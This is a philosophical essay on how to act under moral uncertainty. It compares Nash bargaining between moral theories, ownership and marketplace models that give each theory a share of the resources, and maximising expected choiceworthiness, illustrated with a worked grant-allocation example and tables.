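One candidate for the disagreement point combines the worst result for each theory. In the grant example, these are 10 on all-species utilitarianism, from cash transfers, and 0 on humans-only utilitarianism, from leafleting, so the point is (10, 0). These minimums would come only from options on the *Pareto frontier*, where no alternative is better on one theory without being worse on another, so that a hopeless application cannot shift the point. Another candidate is the *random dictator*, which for Abdullah is the parliament's no-deal lottery,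 (17, 3). The third is an outside default, such as doing nothing or taking whichever option is best on non-moral grounds.

Suppose Abdullah chooses leafleting with probability p and eradication with probability 1 − p. Relative to (10, 0), the gain is 5 + 5p under all-species utilitarianism and 9(1 − p) under humans-only utilitarianism. The Nash product is largest where 0.7/(1 + p) = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4.

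Under the random dictator, all-species utilitarianism gains nothing from a deal at p = 0.4, and humans-only utilitarianism gains nothing from one at p = 2/3. Abdullah's credence in all-species utilitarianism is 0.7, so the Nash solution lies seven-tenths of the way from 0.4 to 2/3, at about 0.59.

| If there is no deal | Disagreement point | What Abdullah should do | Expected value (all-species, humans-only) |
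|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst outcome | (10, 0) | 40% leafleting, 60% eradication | (17, 5.4) |
| A random dictator decides | (17, 3) | 59% leafleting, 41% eradication | (17.9, 3.7) |
| Nobody gets a grant, which scores 0 on both theories | (0, 0) | Eradication | (15, 9) |
| Cash transfers go ahead because they are easiest to administer | (10, 10) | Cash transfers | (10, 10) |

The last row, where cash transfers are the default, is the most troubling. Cash transfers score 10 on humans-only utilitarianism, higher than any other option or lottery, so that theory can block any departure from them, although Abdullah has a credence of only 0.3 in it. If leafleting were the default, all-species utilitarianism could block any departure from leafleting. The default can therefore determine which option is chosen, even though Abdullah's credences and his two theories are the same in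 every row.

None of the candidates is clearly right. No proposal or lottery available to Abdullah scores (10, 0), so that threat could never be carried out. He could run the random dictator lottery, but it counts his credences twice, in the disagreement point and in the exponents. It also needs a further rule for theories that rank two options equal first. An outside default may be a real fact about Abdullah's situation, but how easily he can administer a grant seems irrelevant to how much he should defer to a moral theory.

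Greaves and Cotton-Barratt respond by choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory satisfactory. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, the published version also requires the disagreement point to be reasonably simple and elegant. Testing a theory by its verdicts is legitimate, but if we choose the disagreement point to get verdicts we already accept, the bargaining can't explain why those verdicts are correct.

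### Lotteries and compromises

Suppose first that the eradication proposal falls through and Abdullah has to choose between leafleting and cash transfers. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome for each theory, a chance p of leafleting gives one theory a gain of 10p and the other a gain of 10(1 − p). The product p^0.7 × (1 − p)^0.3 is largest at p = 0.7, so he should toss a coin weighted 70 to 30 towards leafleting. Using the random dictator as the disagreement point gives the same answer, because any change to that lottery makes one of the theories worse off.

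This is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's general result for two theories that disagree about two options. The solution is a lottery weighted by credence, at least when the disagreement point is one of these two. An outside default can shift the weights or make one option certain. If the alternative to a deal were no grant, at (0, 0), Abdullah's chance of funding leafleting would fall from 70% to 40%.

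A third option can remove the need for a lottery. In another of their examples, two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a compromise scores (0.7, 0.7), and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Bargaining selects the compromise with certainty whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The reason is clearer if we score each option under a theory from 0, for that theory's worst result, to 1, for its best. In an example of this shape, with the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is the compromise alone if its score under each theory is at least as high as the agent's credence in that theory. Eradication scores 0.9 under humans-only utilitarianism, where it needs 0.3, but only 0.5 under all-species utilitarianism, where it needs 0.7. Abdullah therefore mixes in some leafleting. If his credence in all-species utilitarianism were from 0.1 to 0.5, he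 would fund only eradication.

MEC would give similar advice in the (0.7, 0.7) example. If we treat the two theories' figures as comparable, it also selects the compromise for credences between 0.3 and 0.7. The rules differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, MEC selects that theory's top-ranked option, while the Nash rule gives that option only a one-third chance and the compromise a two-thirds chance.

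### Splitting the pot

The Nash rule's preference for compromise clearly applies to charity. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James can divide a fixed budget between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. On one theory, animal suffering counts for little and fighting poverty is far better, while on the other, improving animal welfare is far better. James is sure of the relevant facts, and each pound given to a charity does as much good as the last.

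Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many people in James's position are strongly inclined to split the money. MEC can't justify this unless the two charities have exactly equal expected choiceworthiness, in which case every division is equally good. Otherwise, every pound should go to the charity with the higher expected choiceworthiness. My Favourite Theory also sends everything to one charity. The Nash rule does support a split. If James has £100,000 and credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and the disagreement point is set at the worst outcomes, he should give £60,000 to fight poverty and £40,000 to animal welfare.

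To see why, take the logarithm of the Nash product, which turns it into a sum without changing the order of the options:

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂)

The rule thus maximises the expected *logarithm* of the gain, with credences as the probabilities. Doubling a gain adds the same amount to its logarithm whether the gain is large or small, so an extra unit adds less when the gain is already large. The less money the charity favoured by James's first theory has left, the more the logarithm of that theory's gain falls when a further unit is taken away. Economists call someone who values money this way averse to risk. James is averse to moral risk in the same sense, since the rule discourages him from staking everything on one theory.

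But this aversion applies only to the theories' expected scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two theories of equal credence and two equally likely states of the world. Option A scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and the scores are reversed in the other state. Option B scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. If the scores are comparable, MEC ranks the two options equally. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash rule ranks A higher, because A has an expected score of 1.5 on both theories and so a credence-weighted product of 1.5, while the product for B is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Yet in either state, the gap between the two theories' scores is 1 under both options.

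Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main complaint about splitting the pot is that the Nash rule doesn't capture what attracts people to it. James could divide his £100,000 as described, or toss a weighted coin that sends all of it to fight poverty with a 60% chance and all of it to animal welfare otherwise. The two options have the same expected value on each theory, so the Nash rule ranks them equally. But people who want to split a donation would not generally be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. Either each further donation to the same charity does less good, in which case MEC can also recommend splitting, or splitting isn't really better.

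Greaves adds that people also feel drawn to splitting their donations when their doubts are about facts. Someone sure of her moral theory but unsure which of two charities is more effective may want to give to both. The Nash rule doesn't justify this, because with no other theory to bargain with, it maximises expected value. If she is mistaken in wanting to split her donation, James may be making the same mistake.

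Lloyd isn't sure he finds the coin toss implausible. One could also defend it by considering many donors at once. If thousands of people in James's position each tossed the coin, about 60% of the money would go to fight poverty, much as if everyone had split their donation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses an answer to moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and they would rather first settle what a single agent should do.

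A better defence is that the coin toss is exactly as good as the split according to both of James's theories. A rule based only on the theories' evaluations could not prefer the split without giving it an advantage that it has under neither theory, and MEC doesn't prefer the split either. So the complaint defeats the claim that the Nash rule justifies the wish to split, but it gives no independent reason to prefer MEC.

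Lloyd raises a different objection, about theories that are cautious about ordinary risks. His donor, J, has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the future-generations theory is neutral about risk, but on the health theory, the value of giving a share h of the money to global health is the square root of h. On the health theory, 36% of the money for certain is then as good as a 60% chance of all of it, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. If a random dictator decides when there is no deal, the health theory's representative will settle for less than its proportional 60% to avoid the chance of getting nothing. J ends up giving only about half her money to global health. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the share falls to about 43%.

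Lloyd points out that a theory's attitude to lotteries need not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Giving global health less might make sense if the square root meant that later donations did less good, but the theory might value every pound equally and simply be risk-averse. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce its share by a sixth, and it is hard to think of one. Human bargainers who fear a breakdown tend to get worse terms because they are in a weaker position, but we don't normally treat that weakness as evidence of what anyone ought to do.

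### High stakes without comparisons

A rule that makes no comparisons between theories can't reflect whether a choice matters more on one theory than on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt distinguish this from a choice having high stakes within a theory, which such a rule can reflect. A choice has high stakes in this sense if it is much more important than a typical choice by that theory's standards. A decision can therefore be unusually important by utilitarian standards and fairly trivial by those of common-sense morality, and saying so requires no common unit of importance.

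The Nash rule responds to stakes of this kind if the agent has several issues to decide. As in the parliament, an agent deciding about both killing and a donation can follow each theory on the issue that is more important according to that theory, which maximizes the Nash product. If she faces only a single choice between two options, such as whether to eat meat, she cannot divide the issues this way under either the Nash rule or the parliament.

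In the grant example, the two simplest rules did not respond when leafleting's score on humans-only utilitarianism fell from 0 to −1,000. The Nash rule does no better, even though it uses the size of differences. With the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, it still gives leafleting a 40% chance, because the disagreement point also falls to −1,000. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, leafleting's chance rises from about 59% to 61%.

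This happens because the no-deal lottery, which gives leafleting a 70% chance, is now far worse for the humans-only side. Its representatives would previously have accepted eradication in place of cash transfers only if the chance of leafleting fell to two-thirds or less. Now they would accept almost any reduction from 70%, so they get worse terms. One would expect this of a desperate party in a real negotiation, but it looks perverse as advice to Abdullah. He has discovered that leafleting is much worse on one of his theories and has learned nothing in its favour, yet he should apparently become slightly more willing to choose it.

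Changing a score in the other column would have a more sensible effect. If eradication scored 17 instead of 15 on all-species utilitarianism, it would be seven-tenths of the way up that theory's range and would win outright under the worst-outcome version. So the Nash rule responds to stakes within a theory, but whether it responds in the right direction depends on which score changes and what happens without a deal.

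### A small theory with enormous claims

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the strongest argument for the bargaining approach may be that it helps avoid fanaticism, where a theory with tiny credence controls a decision because the stakes are enormous on that theory. They imagine someone who is almost certain of common-sense morality but has a slight credence that taking a holiday is as bad as walking past a drowning child. It can seem fanatical for her to give up holidays for good on that basis. If the slight credence is 1%, the Nash rule gives her a 99% chance of taking the holiday, whether the disagreement point is the worst outcomes or the random dictator. That chance would be the same even if the holiday were a thousand times worse on the demanding theory.

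The protection isn't complete, because an outside default can put the 99% theory in a very weak bargaining position. Suppose a breakdown in bargaining would be dreadful by the 99% theory's standards, but no worse by the 1% theory's standards than letting the 99% theory have its way. The 1% theory then gets its way outright if, by the 99% theory's standards, the gain from giving in rather than facing a breakdown is more than 99 times the loss from giving in rather than getting its own way. This seems no less fanatical than the behaviour the rule was supposed to prevent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also leave open whether fanaticism is always a fault, since it may sometimes be right to avoid killing because of a small remaining credence that killing is gravely wrong.

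The same insensitivity to scale also causes trouble when the stakes are low. A theory on which the options differ only slightly has as much influence as one on which they differ enormously, if the agent has equal credence in both. And if a theory assigns the same value to all the options and the disagreement point, its gain is always zero, so the whole product is zero whatever the agent does. Greaves notes that the approach therefore gives almost no guidance once the agent has any credence in such a theory, and considers this a bad result. Someone could remove such theories before the bargaining begins, but a theory with a minute preference would still have full influence. Under MEC, a completely indifferent theory adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and a nearly indifferent one has almost no effect.

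Other theories can't be included in the bargaining because they don't rank lotteries by expected value. Lloyd mentions theories that give extra weight to the worst possible outcome, and Sergio Tenenbaum's argument that a risk can change what kind of act someone performs, not just the probability that she performs a forbidden one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit they don't know how to include such theories, though they think MEC has the same difficulty.

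### The verdict and the replies

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, which rescales the theories' figures to have equal spread and does not rely on comparisons that hold independently of the rescaling. They objected mainly to the Nash rule's peculiar aversion to moral risk and to the fact that its advice can change when an agent considers two decisions together instead of separately. They thought that fanaticism was the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion.

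Greaves and Cotton-Barratt repeated that verdict in the abstract of a 2023 working paper but softened it in their 2024 article. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote them as writing in the article that bargaining is not obviously superior to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a bargaining theory of their own. One way they suggest to avoid choosing by lottery, similar to Bostrom's, is for the agent to imagine the lottery and take the option most likely to win it. They argue that a theory of this kind should recommend a definite course of action. They leave open whether to adopt the proposal, because one of them finds randomising plausible even when a life is at stake and another finds it wildly unattractive.

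The proposal makes the choice of disagreement point more important for Abdullah. If the disagreement point is the worst outcomes, eradication has a 60% chance in the lottery, so he should fund eradication. If it is the random dictator, leafleting has a 59% chance, so he should fund leafleting. Before, this choice changed the lottery's chances by 19 percentage points, but now it changes which grant he should make. The proposal also brings back the problem with Bostrom's version.

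A defender therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on liking the results for choosing one disagreement point. Kaczmarek and colleagues, and Lloyd in his own paper, look for that reason in ownership. If each theory starts out owning a share of the agent's money proportional to her credence in it, then without a deal each share goes where that theory recommends.

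## Theories as owners of a share of resources

Plant and Lloyd each developed an ownership account in 2022. Lloyd did so as a summer fellow at the Happier Lives Institute, the research organisation that also published Plant's essay. In 2025, Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant and Lloyd, published a later version called Moral Marketplace Theory.

All three works start from many people's wish to split the donation in cases like James's. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends, a principle they call *proportionality*. They add that Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already divides large sums among "worldviews" in something like this way, though its worldviews differ over facts as well as morals.

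### The rule

In Lloyd's model, a person imagines an agent for each moral theory she has some credence in. Each agent owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that agent's theory, and can spend it in any way the person could. Each agent is certain that its theory is true and ranks outcomes as the theory does, so it cares how the other agents spend their shares. The agents can make binding contracts with each other. An option is appropriate if and only if it is the sum of what all the agents do in some equilibrium of this model.

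If no contract would benefit everyone involved, each agent spends her share on what her theory ranks highest, which gives a proportional split. If several contracts would benefit everyone involved, the model needs a rule for choosing among them. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash formula without exponents and take the proportional split as the disagreement point. Lloyd wants a rule that also covers theories that don't rank lotteries by expected value, so he tentatively adopts *position maximin*. A contract is eligible under this rule only if it leaves no agent worse off than she would be without a contract, and no other contract would make one agent better off without making another worse off. An agent's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of eligible contracts that she doesn't prefer to it. The rule selects the contract that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible.

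### The grant as a divisible budget

Suppose Abdullah has £100,000 to divide among the three proposals, and the scores in the grant table show what the whole sum would achieve. Suppose also that returns are linear, so each pound given to a proposal does as much good as the last. The all-species agent then owns £70,000 and the humans-only agent owns £30,000.

| Division of the £100,000 | All-species | Humans-only |
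|---|---|---|
| £70,000 leafleting, £30,000 cash transfers (no deal) | 17 | 3 |
| £40,000 leafleting, £60,000 eradication | 17 | 5.4 |
| £53,333 leafleting, £46,667 eradication | 17.7 | 4.2 |
| £66,667 leafleting, £33,333 eradication | 18.3 | 3 |

The second and fourth rows mark the limits of what both agents would accept, and the third lies halfway between them. Position maximin selects the halfway deal because moving in either direction makes one agent less satisfied. The Nash formula without exponents selects the same deal.

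To reach that deal, the humans-only agent moves her £30,000 from cash transfers to eradication. This lowers the score on her own theory by 0.3 points and raises the score on all-species utilitarianism by 1.5. In return, the all-species agent moves £16,667 from leafleting to eradication, which lowers the score on her theory by 0.83 points and raises the score on humans-only utilitarianism by 1.5. The outcome is better on both theories than the plain 70/30 split, and cash transfers get nothing, although they are the best option on humans-only utilitarianism.

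The scores match those of the parliament's lotteries, but nobody has to gamble, because Abdullah can carry out the deal by dividing the money. This depends heavily on the assumption of linear returns, and a campaign that stops halfway to eradication may let the disease come back. If eradication achieved nothing without the full £100,000, the all-species agent would refuse to fund it, since full funding would give her a score of 15 when she can have 17. Without a lottery, the two agents would then have nothing to trade, and the 70/30 split would remain.

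The two ways of choosing a deal give different results if Abdullah divides his all-species credence among three identical theories. Position maximin still gives leafleting £53,333, because the three agents prefer the same deals. The Nash formula without exponents would raise leafleting's share of the money, as it raised leafleting's chance in the lottery.

### Plant's types of case

Plant sorts cases by whether the resources can be divided and by how the theories' priorities relate.

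| Priorities | Divisible resources | Indivisible resources |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent: the theories favour the same thing | Everything goes to it | Choose it |
| Conflicting: each theory's favourite works against the other's | Trade | Trade over time, or the stronger theory prevails |
| Unrelated: neither favourite affects the other | Split the money | Does not arise |

When two theories have the same priorities, they have nothing to negotiate. For example, if both favour the same charity, it gets all the money. The last cell is empty because when only one option can be chosen, one theory gets its favourite and the other loses out.

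The case for trade is strongest when the theories' spending would otherwise cancel out. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people. If she gives fractions f, c and m of her savings to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the result scores 10f − 10c + 3m on the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. If each theory's agent controls half the money, one will fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, for a score of 0 on both theories. If they agree to spend everything on nets, the result scores 3 on both.

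Plant suggests that such a deal may fail when the shares are very unequal. An agent with £1,000 might prefer to spend it all on her own cause and put up with £1 of opposition. But this follows only if the compromise must cover all the money. On the figures above, each agent could move £1 to the nets. Each would lose 7 by giving up her own favourite and gain 13 from the other's change of plan. The larger owner could still spend her other £999 on her own cause.

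In Plant's example of unrelated priorities, someone has 60% credence in a theory that puts reducing risks to humanity's survival first and 40% in one that puts poverty first. Neither use of money affects the other, so Plant expects a 60/40 split. Abdullah's case shows that this isn't always right. His two theories' favourite options don't work against each other either, yet his agents can trade because eradication is a good second choice for both. With linear returns, whether the agents can gain from trade depends on whether some option is better on both theories than at least one mixture of the two favourites. If we score options on each theory so that its own favourite gets 1 and the other theory's favourite gets 0, an option passes this test when its two scores add up to more than 1. Eradication passes, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9.

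The model also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Plant estimates that someone with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view, on which people in rich countries must give away much of what they have, would give about 10% or slightly more. Kaczmarek and colleagues complicate this with the case of George, who has saved for his dream car. Common-sense morality permits him to buy it or to give the money to charity, so the agent for common sense has no objection to donating her share and nothing to gain from it. They stipulate that George may do either.

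The problem with that stipulation is that it lets George buy the car even though donating would be a Pareto improvement, better on Singer's theory and no worse on the other. Nash's conditions rule out such choices. The stipulation would also seem to let someone order foie gras when she has some credence that animals matter and would enjoy the risotto just as much. That was the simplest case for thinking that moral doubt should affect what people do, so an account of moral uncertainty should get it right.

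The least settled cases are indivisible choices where the theories' priorities conflict. Plant's example is a diner who would prefer meat to salad. She has 40% credence that eating the meat is seriously wrong and 60% that either dish is permissible. Plant considers four outcomes. A plate with some of each is still gravely wrong on the first view and hardly better on the second. A 40/60 lottery ignores the stakes. If the stronger theory prevails, she eats the meat, just as My Favourite Theory recommends. Plant prefers a bargain over time, in which she has the salad and the permissive theory gets something later, perhaps more charity work. He thinks the stronger side would usually offer this because it will want cooperation in future. But he grants that adjusting the metaphor can give different results. The diner would also have to know what else her theories want before she could choose a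 dish.

### Why moral doubt might be different

Splitting money between options is often a poor response to doubt about facts. Lloyd cites research in which savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. They were dividing their money evenly among the funds on the list, whatever the prospects of stocks and bonds. As Greaves suspected, a donor who splits her money between moral theories may be making a similar mistake.

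Lloyd replies that, on reflection, he still finds splitting intuitive under moral uncertainty but not under factual uncertainty, and he argues that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. One difference, he says, is that a gambler can measure all her possible results in money, but moral theories share no common unit. Without one, there is no expected value that a proportional split could fail to maximise.

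This works only if intertheoretic comparisons are impossible, and Abdullah's theories make that claim hard to defend. MacAskill and colleagues think that two forms of utilitarianism that differ only about animals obviously place the same value on saving a human life. Lloyd disagrees, arguing that humans-only utilitarianism never allows harming a person to benefit animals, so one could equally say that it values people more. He admits that he has no conclusive argument. He also accepts that nothing in the model would change if Abdullah moved his 0.3 credence to a version of the humans-only theory with stakes a hundred times higher, but Lloyd thinks no such version exists.

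His second point concerns repetition. Someone who bets on many rolls of a die can be almost sure of doing best overall by maximising expected value, because good and bad luck average out. Moral error doesn't average out, since a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of exactly that type. But many factual errors don't average out either. A doctor who is unsure whether a drug works will be right about all her patients or wrong about all of them, and that doesn't make it sensible to give the drug to 60% of them.

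Lloyd's other argument is that treating moral doubt like factual doubt leads to a regress. Moral theories disagree about how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. Someone unsure how cautious to be would then also be unsure how to treat her moral doubt, then unsure how to treat that further doubt, and so on. Rejecting the parallel allows her to be certain of the property rights theory but gives her no reason to be, and Plant concedes that she might well divide her credence between his approach and its rivals.

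Plant argues from two cases. In the first, you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, you can either save one life or convert someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and which values a conversion as much as a billion lives. MEC treats the two choices alike. Plant thinks that taking the gamble in the first case is not a mistake, but that choosing the conversion in the second is, because the benefit very likely has no value at all. Readers who share his reaction have some reason to treat moral doubt differently from empirical doubt, but those who would refuse both gambles have less, because they object to tiny probabilities in general.

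### Where the shares come from

Even if moral doubt is special, it doesn't follow that each theory should own a share of the resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credence as bargaining power and let the formula determine how the money is divided. The ownership model divides the money from the start, so anyone who doubts that a donor should split her money will also doubt this model.

Lloyd defends the starting point by comparing moral uncertainty with scarcity. Societies can't satisfy everybody's wishes, and one good solution is to give people fair shares and let them trade, since under ideal conditions each trade benefits both sides. Likewise, a donor with unlimited money could fund the charity each theory ranks highest and would have no problem to solve. The comparison explains why trade is attractive, but it gives less support to fair shares. People have claims to resources because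 they can be badly off without them. When humans-only utilitarianism gets no money, the only people deprived are those whom cash transfers would have helped, and they would have the same claim whatever Abdullah's credences were.

A better argument for proportional shares assumes that a theory's share depends on credence, and that dividing a theory into near-identical versions shouldn't change their combined share. Shares must then add up in the same way as credences, which only happens if they are proportional to credence. If Abdullah instead divided money in proportion to the squares of his credences, all-species utilitarianism would get 84%, but only 64% once he counted it as three equally likely versions. Plant lists this kind of robustness as something we want from an account of moral uncertainty. The argument therefore gives a good reason to make shares proportional if theories should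 own shares at all, but it doesn't show that they should.

### Careers, bodies and single choices

Time is harder to divide than money. Lloyd describes Kathleen, who is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. According to one of her theories, the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and according to the other, it most needs donations to global health. The second theory's agent can sell its share of her working hours to the first theory's agent in return for money. Kathleen might then spend more of her career on climate research than her credences alone would suggest, and give everything she can spare to global health.

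The result depends on the job market. If climate research is open only to people who do it full-time, the climate agent has to buy all of the other agent's hours. If it can't afford them, Kathleen should work full-time in something lucrative, such as software, and divide her donations. This is awkward but not absurd, since a couple with two jobs and one car has to plan in much the same way.

Some choices can't be divided between theories, even by trading hours. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker is evenly split between a view on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both views, while saving the canaries scores 20 on the first and 5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open saves some of each animal and scores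 16 on the first view and 8 on the second. Dividing the bricks for blocking a shaft between the two shafts kills every animal.

Half the bricks are no use here, so Lloyd gives each agent a ticket in a random dictator lottery and lets the agents make contracts before the draw. In the mine, a lottery without contracts has an expected score of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Both agents do better by promising to leave the shafts open whoever wins. When a resource comes in many indivisible units, Lloyd holds a separate lottery for each unit, so that the overall division is close to proportional.

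Tickets solve the mine case because a good compromise exists. They are more troubling when someone has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley, because she must then take a 10% chance of pushing him. Choosing the likeliest option instead avoids the push but leaves the minority theory with no influence. Under that rule, if Abdullah's £100,000 were an indivisible grant, leafleting would get all of it with a 53% chance of being chosen, whereas eradication gets almost half of a divisible budget.

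### Paying to learn more ethics

Information is valuable when it improves later choices, and many people study ethics for that reason. But an agent who is certain of her theory has nothing to learn, and new arguments can reduce her share. Plant imagines a philanthropist with 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, who expects to end up at 50% in each if she studies. The first theory's agent would gain from the study and the second's would lose (Plant's essay reverses the two), and Plant doesn't know what they would agree on. He suggests adding some undecided agents but doesn't say what they would do with their money.

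Lloyd has an answer when the oracle is infallible. A person with 100 units to spend is evenly divided between two theories. Each theory's favourite purchase is worth 10 a unit on that theory and −10 on the other, and a compromise is worth 9 a unit on both. Without the oracle, the theories' agents agree on the compromise, which scores 900 on each theory. With it, each agent is certain that the oracle will endorse her theory and give her all the money, so she expects a score of 1,000 minus the fee. Both agents therefore want to consult the oracle at any fee below 100, which is also the limit under MEC if the two theories are comparable.

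The same reasoning applies when study can mislead. Suppose a course would point Abdullah to the true theory with probability 0.8, whichever theory that is. An agent who is certain of all-species utilitarianism expects the course to raise his credence in it from 0.7 to about 0.80 on average. An agent who is certain of the humans-only theory expects his credence in that theory to rise from 0.3 to about 0.52. Both favour the course if it is cheap enough. Plant's puzzle arises because his agents share a forecast that implies one of them must lose. That forecast is odd, since someone who can foresee how good arguments will change her view should have changed it already. If Abdullah expected the course to convert him to the teacher's view regardless of the truth, one agent would rightly object.

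The agents' reason for agreeing is still strange. Their two forecasts can't both be right, and Abdullah believes neither, because he expects his credence in all-species utilitarianism to stay at 0.7 on average. The agents vote for the course out of overconfidence, whereas MEC recommends it based on what Abdullah believes.

### How much to bargain over at once

Like the parliament's delegates, the agents can often do better by negotiating about several choices together. Lloyd gives an example with two theories of equal credence and two budgets of 100 units, one now and one later. The outcome is worth 750 on each theory if the budgets are handled separately, and 1,100 if each agent controls the budget she cares more about. But the person then has to know which choices belong in the same negotiation.

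Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. For almost anyone, these include plans covering two donations but not plans covering every choice for the rest of her life. This is less arbitrary than picking a scope to suit the result, but it implies that two people with the same credences and opportunities should act differently if one of them is better at planning. Plant thinks this implication only shows that decisions are complicated, as they also are for someone with no moral doubts.

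Lloyd's agents negotiate over the whole sequence of choices in a person's life, with contracts about possible futures. He accepts that this is hard to apply and leaves a usable approximation to later research. The more serious problem arises when the person's evidence or credences change. Lloyd doesn't want her to be bound by the old ones, so at each choice he reconstructs the contracts the agents would have made if she had always had her present evidence and credences.

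Lloyd's own example shows how this can undermine a bargain. A person evenly divided between two theories has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more, part of which might go to something very bad according to the first theory. To insure against that, the first theory's agent lets the second's choose how to spend all the present money. In return, about 75 of the later units, instead of 50, will go to a harmless alternative. If the money arrives, however, Lloyd holds that only about 55 units should go there, because that is what the agents would have agreed had they known it was coming. The first agent has then given up all say over the present money for about 5 extra units instead of the promised 25.

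On Lloyd's figures, the first theory's expected score is 0 without a contract and about 36 with the contract as signed. It falls to about −33 if the person follows Lloyd's rule on both occasions. Lloyd denies any conflict, since each choice has its own model, in which the agents believe their contracts about the future will be enforced. But that belief is false, like the one Bostrom gave his delegates, and an owner who knew the rule would have kept her money.

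## One judge who weighs what each theory reports

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) needs no delegates, bargainers or owners. The person picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to that theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money to either a malaria charity or close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which the charity scores 1,000 and the relatives score 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that gives extra weight to family, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives score 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the relatives' is 40. The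 winner should therefore choose the charity, despite thinking that the relatives are probably the better choice.

### The case for the rule

MEC treats moral uncertainty the same way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this should be the default, since nobody thinks that necessary and contingent propositions need different decision rules, or that propositions about biology need their own. Makins adds that we don't have separate decision theories for the weather, elections and financial markets. Anyone who wants a special rule for moral propositions has to explain what makes them special, as Lloyd and Plant tried to do for the ownership model.

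MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) only when the theories measure options on an interval scale and differences between options can be compared across theories. They treat cases with less information separately, and use the Borda rule for theories that only rank options.

Eating meat is the standard example in MEC's favour. Suppose someone has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is morally as bad as cannibalism, and she likes vegetarian food almost as much. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it might well be appropriate for her to refrain. Under My Favourite Theory she should eat the meat, and if dinner is the only issue, the parliament's lottery gives meat a 60% chance. Under MEC she should refrain as long as the wrong, if it is one, is more than one and a half times as large as the extra pleasure. She can be confident that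 a wrong as bad as cannibalism is large enough without comparing the theories exactly. Makins compares her to a driver who wears a seatbelt without expecting a crash.

MEC also explains why Susan should split the vial between Anne and the chimpanzee. If choiceworthiness is the total welfare that counts on each view, splitting scores 98 if the chimpanzee's welfare counts and 49 if it doesn't, an average of 73.5. Giving the whole vial to either patient averages 50.

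If Abdullah's two columns use the same unit, his sums are:

| Proposal | All-species part (× 0.7) | Humans-only part (× 0.3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan leafleting | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Disease eradication | 10.5 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Cash transfers | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Leafleting wins narrowly. Eradication would win if Abdullah's credence in all-species utilitarianism were between about 0.17 and 0.64, although neither theory ranks it first. The rule also passes a test that the Nash rule failed. If leafleting scored −1,000 instead of 0 on humans-only utilitarianism, its expected choiceworthiness would fall from 14 to −286, and he should fund eradication.

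### Why the theories count as advisers

Calling the theories advisers is an interpretation of MEC, which MacAskill and colleagues present as an extension of expected utility theory. The label fits because each theory contributes only a set of figures to the calculation. It has no votes or money to trade, and the result does not depend on what the theory would settle for or what would happen without a deal.

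Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, read the same sum differently, treating the theories as members of a society, choiceworthiness as their welfare, and credences as weights. MEC then becomes a weighted form of utilitarianism, a kind of sum that the economist John Harsanyi defended with an argument from consistency. Even on this reading, one person collects the members' figures and adds them up, while the members themselves don't act.

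### Putting the reports on one scale

The figures 14, 13.2 and 10 hold only if one humans-only point is worth one all-species point. The grant table alone can't justify that assumption, since an interval-scale theory has no fixed unit. If one humans-only point is worth k all-species points, leafleting scores 14, eradication 10.5 + 2.7k, and cash transfers 7 + 3k.

| Value of one humans-only point | Abdullah's choice under MEC |
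|---|---|
| Less than about 1.3 all-species points | Vegan leafleting |
| Between about 1.3 and 11.7 | Disease eradication |
| More than about 11.7 | Cash transfers |

Any of the three proposals can win, depending on an exchange rate that neither theory supplies.

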